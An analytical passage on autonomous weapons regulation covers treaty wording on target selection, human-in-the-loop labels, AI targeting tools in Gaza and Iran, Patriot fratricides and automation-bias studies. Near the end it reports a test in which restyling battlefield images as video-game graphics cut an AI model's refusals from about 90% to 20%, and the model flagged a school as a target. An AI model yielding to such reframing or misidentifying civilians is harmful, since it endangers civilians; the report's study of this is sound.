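Diplomats spent much of 2024 to 2026 trying to settle the same division of labour using the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". The GGE's agreed conclusions of 2019 referred to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target". Later drafts dropped "identify", then restored it, and switched between "and", "or" and "and/or" to join the verbs.

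"Identify" was difficult because delegations used it to mean different things. *Make It or Break It*, Varella's (2025) report for Reaching Critical Will on the September 2025 session, describes two main readings. Some delegations took it to mean developing a target profile, and others took it to mean recognising objects that match one. The ICRC warned that the first reading could limit the text to weapons that set their own profiles, and so exclude many autonomous weapons. Sari finds five meanings in the group's records.

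| What "identify" might mean | Does the Harpy do it? |
|---|---|
| Detect that something is there | Yes |
| Confirm a target that people chose in advance | No, because nobody has chosen one |
| Match an object to a stored profile | Yes |
| Build the profile | No, people do this before launch |
| Decide that the object is a lawful target | Only by applying a category that people approved |

A definition that requires a weapon to identify, select *and* engage targets excludes the Harpy and nearly every other autonomous weapon in service if its drafter has the fourth meaning of "identify" in mind. A narrow reading of "select" can have a similar effect. In 2018 the United Kingdom suggested that guns like the Phalanx detect targets using parameters that people set, but do not select targets by their own reasoning.

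The ICRC changed its approach during these talks. In 2015 it had defined "select" to include searching, detecting and identifying. In September 2025, when some states insisted on "identify", it proposed defining that word as scanning an environment and matching a person or object to a predetermined target profile. The December 2025 draft kept "identify" without the definition, but added that a weapon is still covered if a human sets the parameters of its targets, which rules out the most restrictive reading.

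The connecting words matter as much. With "or" between all three verbs, autonomy in any one function is enough. A missile that homes in on a radar chosen by its crew might count, because it carries out the engagement itself. With "and", the missile falls outside, and so does software that only recommends targets. Supporters of "and" wanted to protect weapons that forces already use lawfully. (Some of them cited the 2019 conclusions in support, although those conclusions say "or".)

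Supporters of "and/or" feared that if the rules covered only weapons that performed every function without human intervention, a state could exempt a weapon by adding a person who approved each of its choices without thinking. The compromise of November 2024, "identify and/or select, and engage", required autonomous engagement plus at least one of the other two functions. Sari thinks this fails because neither function can be handed over entirely. If a person does all the identifying, down to the individual object, the weapon has nothing left to select.

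Sari would return to the wording of the May 2025 draft, "select and engage", and define selection broadly enough to include identification. This would avoid the dispute over five meanings and cover tasks that fit neither verb well, such as checking the quality of intelligence. Sari also believes it would address the problem of people who approve without thinking. That is less clear, because someone who presses "approve" has still intervened, whichever verbs the text uses. To address this problem, a rule would have to say what the person must have worked out for themselves before pressing the button.

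### What the chair put on record

The group kept all three verbs in its September 2026 report, which, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" so as to cause loss of life, without a human operator intervening. On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch read out how the group had understood the paragraph containing this description.

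According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. A government therefore cannot take a weapon out of the description by calling it defensive or saying it is mainly for reconnaissance.

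He also explained that the description does not cover a weapon if the people who plan, order or carry out the attack choose its specific target or group of targets. A "specific group of targets", he said, is one that those people have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category does not qualify if the weapon determines which objects within it to attack.

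Without this explanation, a government could have called "all enemy tanks in the province" a specific group and excluded almost any weapon. No delegation challenged the explanation at that meeting. Only Turkey responded, saying it understood the whole description as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. The description is still provisional, so states could reopen it when they develop the instrument.

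The word "lethal" also stayed in the description. Varella lists China, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among the countries that wanted it, while many others argued that IHL does not distinguish between weapons by whether they kill. The word may exclude little in practice, because a weapon only has to be capable of killing. Lundgren and Wood complain that this leaves the description far too broad, since even a weapon that shoots only at objects can kill people when debris falls on an inhabited area. On that reading, the Phalanx would count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

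### Naming the functions

Lundgren and Wood doubt that any single definition can serve every purpose. In their November 2026 draft paper, they propose a short base definition to which drafters would add parts as needed. It covers machine-based weapon systems that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes dogs and soldiers. "If properly functioning" means the rules still apply to a weapon that breaks down, which may be when they matter most.

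The optional parts include the level of autonomy, whether the weapon targets people or objects, and whether it operates in a swarm. One part names the functions the machine performs by itself, using a model such as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A treaty could then have a specific rule for, say, "anti-materiel weapons with autonomy in finding, tracking and engaging". This precision is useful because, as Lundgren and Wood point out, a machine that tracks a target after a person has identified it raises far fewer concerns than one that finds a target and hands it to a person to track.

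The UN text calls for an appropriate level of human judgement and control, but it does not specify which tasks people may hand over. Sari calls this kind of standard "an empty shell" until states specify those tasks. A list of functions would at least make them do so.

The function names are still quite coarse. As Lundgren and Wood acknowledge, "find" could mean collecting data, assessing it or flagging an object as hostile, and automating the last of these is far more serious. Their template also has a drafting problem, because the list of functions a drafter fills in replaces "identify, select and engage". Under a literal reading, a weapon that only tracks targets by itself could then count as an autonomous weapon, so a treaty would need to keep the original verbs as a minimum.

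### When one stage shapes the next

Each stage affects how well the next one works, but even a precise list of the functions presents them as independent.

Suppose a drone's software recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 5% of lorries for tanks. In an area with 10 tanks and 100 lorries, it will on average flag nine tanks and five lorries, so more than a third of the vehicles it flags are lorries. In an area with 10 tanks and 20 lorries, the same software will on average flag nine tanks and one lorry. The planner's choice of search area therefore affects how far anyone can trust a match.

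A list of functions would describe both patrols the same way, with a person planning the mission and a machine identifying the targets. It would not show that the planner's choice made one patrol much more dangerous than the other.

The same thing happens when a person acts after the machine. If an operator chooses among the flagged vehicles, the tank that the software missed never appears on the screen, and the five lorries appear with the label "tank". The operator formally selects the target, but only from the options the software presents, which is the problem Ekelhof found in the wider targeting process. Errors at the end of the process can also affect the beginning. If a drone wrongly reports that it missed, staff may send another one to the same place, where rescuers have now gathered.

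Listing functions is still worthwhile, because nobody can examine the links between stages without first knowing who does what. But the list also needs to show what each stage passes to the next, how reliable that output is in that setting, and whether the recipient has the time and information to question it.

### This tank, this column, any tank in the box

Consider a loitering munition with a camera and a stored profile of one type of enemy tank. It can search for tanks and attack them without help. A commander might give it one of three orders:

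- **This tank.** An operator has watched one tank on video and marked it.
- **This column.** A scout has followed six tanks along a road and reported where they are.
- **Any tank in the box.** Intelligence suggests that there are enemy tanks somewhere in a square five kilometres across.

The munition is the same each time, but its legal position changes.

| | This tank | This column | Any tank in the box |
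|---|---|---|---|
| US category for this use | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| In den Bosch's understanding | Exception applies: specific target | Exception applies: specific group | Covered: the weapon chooses within a category |
| Information gathering | People, then the munition as it finds the tank again | People find the column, the munition finds the vehicles in it | People study the area, the munition finds the tanks |
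| Reliability assessment | Mostly people | People for the scout's report, the munition for each match | The munition for each match, to a level of certainty that people set |
| Legal characterisation | People, for this tank | People, for these six tanks | People, for the type of tank |
| Individuation | People, if the munition stays with the same tank | Shared | The munition |

The first order depends on the munition reaching the right tank. If the tank drives behind a wood and an identical one comes out, a munition that recognises only the type may attack the second, although the order was to attack the original. US policy requires procedures meant to prevent this for missiles that lock on after launch.

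The column is the most awkward case. Under both official tests, people have chosen the target, yet the munition still selects which of the six tanks to hit. Which tank it hits may matter a great deal if the first is passing a clinic and the last is in open country. The column may also have changed since the scout's report. If a captured tank with a friendly crew has joined it, that tank will match the profile too. On Sari's account, people have completed individuation only if they verified every vehicle that the munition might identify as part of the column.

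With the third order, people have decided only that this type of tank is a lawful target. The munition has to identify a given object as such a tank, and it may be unable to detect whether the tank is a burnt-out wreck or whether its crew is trying to surrender.

The second and third orders can produce the same strike. If the column is the only armour in the box, the munition will attack one of the same six tanks under either order. Sari accepts that the line between the categories becomes less clear as operators widen the area in which a seeker may lock on to any member of a class. A practical test is whether a seventh tank that arrives would be a target, which it would be only under the box order. If staff cannot say before launch which tanks are in the group, they have chosen a category, even if they call it a group.

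The Americans and the UN draw the line in almost the same place, but they treat the munition itself differently. The Pentagon judges a weapon by its intended use, but this munition would normally still need senior review because it has an autonomous mode, even if commanders planned to use it mostly against single tanks. The UN description is based on what the weapon can do, with an exception that depends on what people decided before a particular attack. In den Bosch did not say whether a munition that can carry out all three orders stops being an autonomous weapon when it receives the first.

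It would make sense to apply the exception only to rules about use. Engineers and weapons reviewers work years before anyone knows which order a commander will give, so rules on design, testing and purchase should assume the order that leaves the most to the munition, among those it can carry out. If the exception covered these rules too, any state could exempt a weapon that searches for its own targets by adding a mode in which the operator picks the target.

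### Where a rule can draw the line

The distinction between a specific target and a category is good enough for deciding which attacks a treaty covers, and it does not depend on what "identify" means. Armed forces can record the order, the group's known members and their last known position, and an investigator can compare the record with what the weapon hit. Some columns will be borderline cases, but they will cause far fewer disputes than the question of when a machine "selects" a target.

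Verification needs a finer division than the stages of the targeting process, and Sari's four elements provide one. A weapons reviewer could ask which elements the machine performs, against which kinds of object, and what evidence shows that it performs them well enough. The answers for the Harpy would mainly concern its library of radar signals, while those for a camera-guided weapon would have to cover objects that resemble targets, tracking, and any learning after it enters service.

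Testers can find faults by measuring functions such as recognition and tracking separately. But they cannot work out how the whole weapon will perform from those results alone, because the search area, the number of similar civilian vehicles and the operator's screen all affect the outcome. They would have to test the complete sequence in conditions like those in which commanders will use the weapon.

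A rule on human control could avoid the word "select" and state what a person must have determined before launch. Depending on the weapon and the place, that might be the individual object, a known group, or a category together with an area, a time limit and a maximum number of strikes. A commander who orders strikes on "any tank" in a five-kilometre box would then know whether the order was lawful without having to work out who had selected the tank.

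## Do the labels in, on and out of the loop measure control?

A loop label describes how a weapon's firing controls work, not whether the person using them can recognise a bad target or has time to check for one. Two forces can both have a human in the loop even if officers in one reject every doubtful target and officers in the other approve whatever appears on the screen.

### Two operators with the same label

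Suppose software nominates vehicles for attack and an operator must approve each strike. The operator is in the loop however many vehicles the software nominates. A proper check takes four minutes, because the operator has to replay the video and ask another unit whether friendly troops are nearby. The operator can check every vehicle if the software nominates 10 an hour, but if it nominates 60, the operator can check only 15 and must guess about, refuse or delay the other 45.

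Information matters as much as time. An operator who sees live video may notice that a "tank" is a tractor, but one who sees only a red symbol has no way to check what the system has identified. The operator must also be free to refuse. If a commander demands written reasons for every refusal but none for approvals, tired staff will tend to approve.

As Ekelhof warned about the wider targeting process, operators can judge only what the software has not already filtered out. Engineers choose what the software searches for, and commanders set the confidence threshold for nominating a target.

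### DiNapoli's case for dropping the loop

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues on four grounds that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop.

The first problem is that the loop has no clear beginning or end. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on. If it includes only speed and distance, the driver is supervising, which puts them on the loop. The same problem arises with the drones that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. If a pilot orders a drone to attack and the drone works out how, people could reasonably place the pilot in, on or out of the loop.

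The second objection is that the label sets no minimum standard for what the human does. DiNapoli borrows a list of nine roles from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, and a person in any of them counts as a human in the loop. The person may be there to correct errors, slow the process down, take the blame, or be a "warm body" whose job somebody wants to preserve.

The US Army's C-RAM, a land-based relative of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, shows how little an operator in the loop may do. The operator authorises the gun to fire, but a former operator quoted by DiNapoli says this "starts to reach the limits" of human reaction time. That may be acceptable because the gun shoots at mortar rounds, but not because an operator approves the firing.

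The third objection is that the labels draw attention to the operator and away from the designers. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, who had lost track of which station was steering the ship. Federal investigators later found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made such errors more likely.

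The last objection is that the label makes the machine central and defines people by their relation to it, although war is a human activity in which the machine should be a tool.

The second objection is the strongest. Drafters can largely answer the first by defining the loop, for example as the period from a weapon's activation to its strike. The third is a good reason to have rules on design as well, as US policy does, but regulators can write those rules and still use the labels. The fourth is more about how people should think about war than about whether the labels measure anything.

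DiNapoli would replace the concept of the loop with "meaningful human control", which generally exists if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can do this by designing and testing the system, by operating it, or by supervising it. Less involvement in one requires more in another. On this view, C-RAM can be under human control even in its fully automatic mode, because engineers wrote and tested the rules it follows.

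This describes where control comes from better than the loop labels do, but like them it sets no threshold for how much a person must understand or how far they must be able to shape the result. DiNapoli regards this flexibility as a strength and compares it to the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law. But courts have worked out what that standard requires by applying it to a great many cases, and there is no comparable body of decisions on autonomous weapons. Without one, a force could say that its testing makes up for weak supervision, and outsiders would have little basis for disagreeing.

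### When software nominates and people approve

The label "in the loop" is least informative for decision-support systems, because they never fire and so a human is always in the loop, at least formally. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for SIPRI, compares these systems with autonomous weapons.

| | Autonomous weapon | AI decision-support system |
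|---|---|---|
| Role | Carries out a decision that people made in general terms | Informs a decision that people make about a particular target |
| Place in the targeting process | Carrying out the mission | Potentially every phase |
| How a false identification causes harm | Directly, unless something stops the attack | Indirectly, if a person believes it and acts on it |
| Main legal concern | Whether users can foresee and control the effects | Whether users rely on the software too much |
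| Duty to review new weapons legally | Clearly applies | May not apply |

The important difference is that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will attack, whereas a person still has a chance to notice when decision-support software makes the same mistake. That protection depends on the person's ability to question the output. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can turn the software into a "de facto" autonomous weapon, because the operator passively approves whatever it recommends.

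The two categories also overlap in practice. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun therefore suggest looking at how a force uses a system, including the surroundings, the system's connections to weapons, and the procedures that determine who can authorise what.

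"Decision support" is a broad term. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. A program that puts a name on a strike list leaves people much less of the targeting decision than one that translates intercepted messages, which leaves them nearly all of it.

A force can automate much of the targeting process without building an autonomous weapon. In 2020 the US Army tested one system that compiled data from many sensors, a second that recognised threats in the data and generated coordinates, and a third that matched targets with weapons. According to DiNapoli, the Army lawyer Michael Meier pointed out that none of the three is a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover them. If an officer approves the final match, the whole chain has a human in the loop, even though software found and located the target and chose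 the weapon.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The best-known examples are two systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza since the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew) recommends targets to analysts. Lavender, according to its critics, identified individuals as suspected militants.

Much of the public information about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) reported the allegations but could not verify the officers' accounts. The table separates what Israel has acknowledged from what others allege.

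| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel uses AI to produce target recommendations quickly for human analysts | Israeli military, November 2023 | Acknowledged |
| An officer must sign off on every recommendation | Israeli intelligence official, to the Washington Post | Official account of the rule, not evidence of how officers applied it |
| Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed up to 37,000 people | Unnamed officers | Alleged |
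| Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, and the army knew this | Unnamed officers | Alleged |
| Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man | Unnamed officers | Alleged and disputed |
| Four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations | Human Rights Watch | Finding of an outside investigation |
| The tools have reduced harm to civilians | Israeli military | Asserted |

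According to the excerpts in Longreads (2024), one officer called the human role a "rubber stamp". The officers also said that nobody had to check why Lavender had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence.

The Israeli military rejects this account. Fortune also reported its reply that it strikes only military targets and operatives and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. The IDF (2024) describes these tools as support for intelligence analysis that makes military activity more precise. It told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that "if anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage".

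In *What is Human in Judgment?*, outside researchers Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also consider the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", citing later Washington Post reporting. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

That explanation would change who was responsible but not show that the people approving strikes had much control. A commander who accepts a certain confidence level has accepted a rate of error for the whole list before anyone reviews a name. Whether those errors are caught then depends on the review. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

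The allegations could be true even if officers followed the official rule, since an officer can sign off on a target after 20 seconds or after an hour. One person would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each, and 18,500 hours at half an hour each, but the loop label would be the same in both cases.

What the officer checks also matters. If the allegation is right, the main check was whether the target was male. That could reveal that the software had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had wrongly marked a man as a militant, which was probably the more common error.

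### Maven and the war with Iran

US forces reportedly relied heavily on decision-support software in the 2026 war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues cite Bloomberg's March reporting that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They consider such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

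In earlier work with Maven, a US Army corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Little is lost if most of the missing staff would have been copying data between systems. But some of them might have noticed that a building had changed hands or that two reports conflicted.

None of this shows that officers approved Iranian targets carelessly. Software that collects and sorts information faster can leave them more time for judgement, but they have less if commanders use all the time saved to strike more targets. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know how long people spent on each nomination and how often they rejected one.

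### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries have examined human supervision of the Patriot in much more detail. During the invasion of Iraq, one Patriot crew decided to fire on a British Tornado, and another Patriot fired automatically on the US Navy jet in CNA's study. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. A human was in the loop for the first, but not in any useful sense for the second.

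The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. It appeared on the Patriot crew's screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification system, got no answer, and fired in accordance with their rules of engagement.

The inquiry summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes:

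- The software's criteria for recognising such missiles covered models from all over the world, when they should have focused on those that Iraq had.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.
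- Its training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The crew had the authority to refuse but very little reason to, because their main evidence was the software's output and the identification check that should have corrected it also failed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the system engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But because there were so few enemy missiles, those two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Crews who had learned to trust almost every alarm were badly prepared for conditions where real targets were so rare.

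Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the problem to decisions made years earlier. Hawley served on a US Army research team that studied the shootdowns at a general's request. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and relied on routine drills for training. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

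These findings support DiNapoli's point that control depends on designers and trainers as well as operators. They also show why testing cannot simply replace supervision. Testing revealed the fault, but the people who could have acted on the results did not do so effectively.

Two incidents are too few to show how often supervision fails, and the Patriot has changed since 2003. More checking would also have slowed the crews, and a slower crew might have let through one of the nine enemy missiles. The panel judged that the Patriot had successfully engaged eight of them and probably the ninth.

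### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show how often people follow bad advice, although under much gentler conditions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw each picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the adviser had been tested extensively and others that testing was still under way.

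People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI might make operators overconfident, but the researchers did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so other differences between the groups may explain the pattern.

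Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The results on AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to find the right answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
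| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to make an error by following the AI. They also switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while this made little difference to how often the civilians switched. This is encouraging, since operators should trust a tested system more.

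The comparison does not prove that military training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets were better at the task from the start, and the civilians did little better than chance. The predicted rates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but the civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The last row probably overstates how often people distrusted the AI. The study counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Judging by the number of rounds, it also seems to count people who started with the right answer and kept it as having "rejected" correct advice.

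The general tendency probably transfers to combat. Some people, including future officers, will follow a machine into an error that they could have spotted by looking at the picture. The percentages do not transfer, for several reasons:

- The advice was wrong about half the time. A fielded system should be right far more often, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation.
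- The cadets were volunteers answering a 12-minute survey. They had no enemy trying to deceive them, no commander waiting and no lives at stake.
- The experiment tested only whether people followed wrong advice. It did not test whether they would miss a danger that the software had failed to flag.
- The analysis left out the harder rounds, in which participants could not see one of the aircraft's features and so could not check the advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position.

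### Why keep the labels?

The best reason to keep the labels is that they identify what happens if the human does nothing. A weapon that needs approval holds its fire when the operator is confused, distracted or cut off by jamming, whereas a weapon that the operator can only veto fires. The Tornado case shows that this difference can matter even when supervision is poor. The British inquiry thought that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, an option that an automatic mode takes away.

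An inspector can also test this default by withholding approval or cutting the radio link and seeing whether the weapon fires. Testing whether someone has "meaningful" control is much harder. The inspector would still need records of which mode crews used in combat, since a weapon like the Patriot can switch modes.

The labels also mark a legal difference between advising and applying force. A person who receives advice can verify the target and call off the attack, and IHL requires them to do so if necessary. Investigators can later ask that person why they approved the attack. If regulators treated all targeting software as a weapon, they might have to apply weapons rules to maps and translation tools, which would be excessive. However, a program that nominates people for attack needs much closer scrutiny than a map.

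Finally, the labels are simple enough for politicians and soldiers to use. A 2024 White House framework, quoted by DiNapoli, included a rule that most people can understand without technical explanation: it barred US agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Defense Science Board used the idea sensibly after the Patriot shootdowns. According to Hawley, it recommended moving towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach and training crews on confusing scenarios with unbriefed surprises. The label described who should decide, and the training was meant to prepare that person to decide well.

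### What would make a label mean control?

A rule could keep the labels and add conditions that testers can measure. The table lists one condition for each thing the labels leave out.

| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The time available for a decision, compared with the time a trained operator needs for a full check | Operators regularly have less time than they need |
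| Information | What the operator can check without relying on the software's own conclusion | The operator sees only a symbol or a score |
| Workload | Decisions per operator per hour in the busiest expected conditions | Checks get shorter as the queue grows |
| Ability to refuse | How many deliberately planted errors operators reject, and whether they can stop an attack in time | Operators approve the planted errors, or need permission to refuse |
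| Choice of options | Who set the software's criteria and confidence level, and what it filtered out | Nobody can recover the discarded evidence |

Planted errors are especially useful because the overall rejection rate can be misleading. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. One team rejects 40 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. Another rejects 5 wrong ones and 35 right ones. Both teams rejected 4% of the nominations, but the first missed 10 errors and the second missed 45. Testers can tell the teams apart only if they know which nominations were wrong.

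These tests should take place after operators have used the software long enough to expect it to be right. They should also include targets that the software has missed, since an operator who reviews only the software's nominations may never notice them.

The same conditions can apply to a human on the loop, except that the available time runs from when the operator could first notice a mistake until the last moment a stop command would work. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene, so the conditions have to apply to the people who plan the mission. They need enough time and information to set the target profile, area and duration, and the authority to refuse to launch.

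A regulator might require an operator to approve each strike, with live video and at least five minutes per target, and require operators to catch at least nine out of ten errors planted to test them. If the number of nominated targets then doubled and operators began to miss more than one in ten of the planted errors, the system would still have a human in the loop but would no longer meet the rule, and the force would have to add staff or slow down.

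## Why is it hard to predict what an autonomous weapon will do?

An operator who approves each strike can sometimes stop a weapon that does something unexpected, but a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall has to predict what it will do. This is hard because the weapon's behaviour depends on what it encounters, and nobody can list everything it might encounter in a war. Testing reduces the uncertainty, but only for conditions similar to those of the tests. Some common remedies, such as time limits, mainly reduce the harm from misidentification and don't make the weapon any less likely to misidentify a given object.

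### Outputs, performance and effects

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) starts from the idea that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. It is one of several studies on autonomous weapons from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises these studies and adds that predictability depends partly on the surroundings and on how well the people involved understand the system, so it is not a fixed quality that people can measure the same way everywhere.

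The word also covers three different things: a weapon's outputs, its performance, and the effects of an attack.

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as how far someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their "predictability problem" includes correct outcomes as well as errors, because software can follow its instructions exactly and still do something that nobody foresaw or wanted. In a January 2026 test in Sweden, a small drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. If a tank had been nearby, a commander might have expected the drone to hit that first, but the drone could have chosen another target without any fault in its software.

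Performance is how often the system gets things right in a given environment. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is about predictability in the sense of being able to anticipate measures such as performance and safety. Testers may know that a drone recognises nine in ten tanks on open ground but not which ones it will miss.

An attack's effects on people and objects depend on the surroundings as well as the weapon, so they can be unpredictable even when the weapon's mechanism is very simple. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) groups mines with toasters and old thermostats as devices whose response to an input is easy to predict.

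| What someone wants to predict | Pressure mine on a path | Camera-guided drone hunting tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Easy: enough weight sets it off | Hard for objects unlike those in its training images |
| Performance | Fairly easy, from tests on similar ground | Possible for terrain, weather and vehicles like those tested |
| Effects | Very hard: it may kill a soldier tomorrow, a farmer in ten years, or nobody | Depends on who is near the target when the drone strikes |

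Someone who correctly predicts an autonomous weapon's output, such as its choice of target, can still be wrong about its effects. A Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 is an example. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that people programmed the drone to fly towards a petrol station and that software then chose the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks. The drone exploded nearby before reaching its target and killed three civilians.

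The UN expert group dropped "predictable" from its text without settling whether the word referred to a weapon's outputs or its effects. A rule requiring only predictable outputs would barely restrict mines, whereas one requiring predictable effects would prohibit most uses of them.

### Terrain the software has not seen

Image-recognition software learns which visual features tend to go with which labels in its training images. If the tanks in those images mostly stand among trees, the software may rely partly on the trees to recognize tanks. In a desert that clue is missing, but the software may still produce a label, sometimes with high confidence.

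Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call this weakness "brittleness": performance can fall quickly when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways that a person would consider irrelevant. They also describe a less obvious form, which could arise if engineers trained a weapon on images from many climates but tested and adjusted it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each adjustment would make the weapon work better in Europe but might make it work worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images. They base this argument on how machine learning works, not on measurements of a weapon.

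In November 2026, the US evaluation firm Vals AI tested leading general-purpose AI models, not weapons. It showed them computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 90% of requests in one sequence, but only about 20% when the researchers restyled the same images to look like video-game graphics.

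The new style probably made the exercise look like a game, so this result has more to do with whether the model refuses than with how well it recognises what is in the scene. A company building a weapon would also try to remove refusals altogether. But the change of style had no bearing on whether anything in the scene was a lawful target, and it still changed the output in most cases.

Vals also used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military compound. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of responses, while OpenAI's three models never marked it. One model's good performance on a task is therefore weak evidence of how another model will perform, even when both are among the most capable available.

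According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, Anthropic replied that Vals had tested image recognition, not the model's competence in any real military operation. The company also said that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

### An enemy who wants it to fail

An autonomous weapon can make errors by chance in unfamiliar terrain, and an enemy can also look for errors and cause them on purpose. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune on neural networks that could identify objects about as well as people. The researchers found images that looked like static or wavy lines to people, but that the networks labelled as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

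Even crude tricks can fool image-recognition software. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the software identified the apple as an iPod. A soldier would find this error very hard to anticipate, because no person would make it.

Newer systems may resist these particular tricks, but an enemy needs only one that works and can use it against every weapon with the same software. This makes average failure rates misleading. If a drone misidentifies one ordinary scene in 1,000, and the enemy discovers which scene and recreates it, the drone may fail nearly every time.

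Military drones are also vulnerable to false data about things other than the target. For example, a false position signal could make a drone search the wrong valley, even if it recognises every vehicle there correctly.

### Learning and updates

Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stop. A system with continual learning keeps changing as it receives new data in use. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that certification may no longer be a reliable guide to such a weapon's behavior once it meets conditions absent from its tests.

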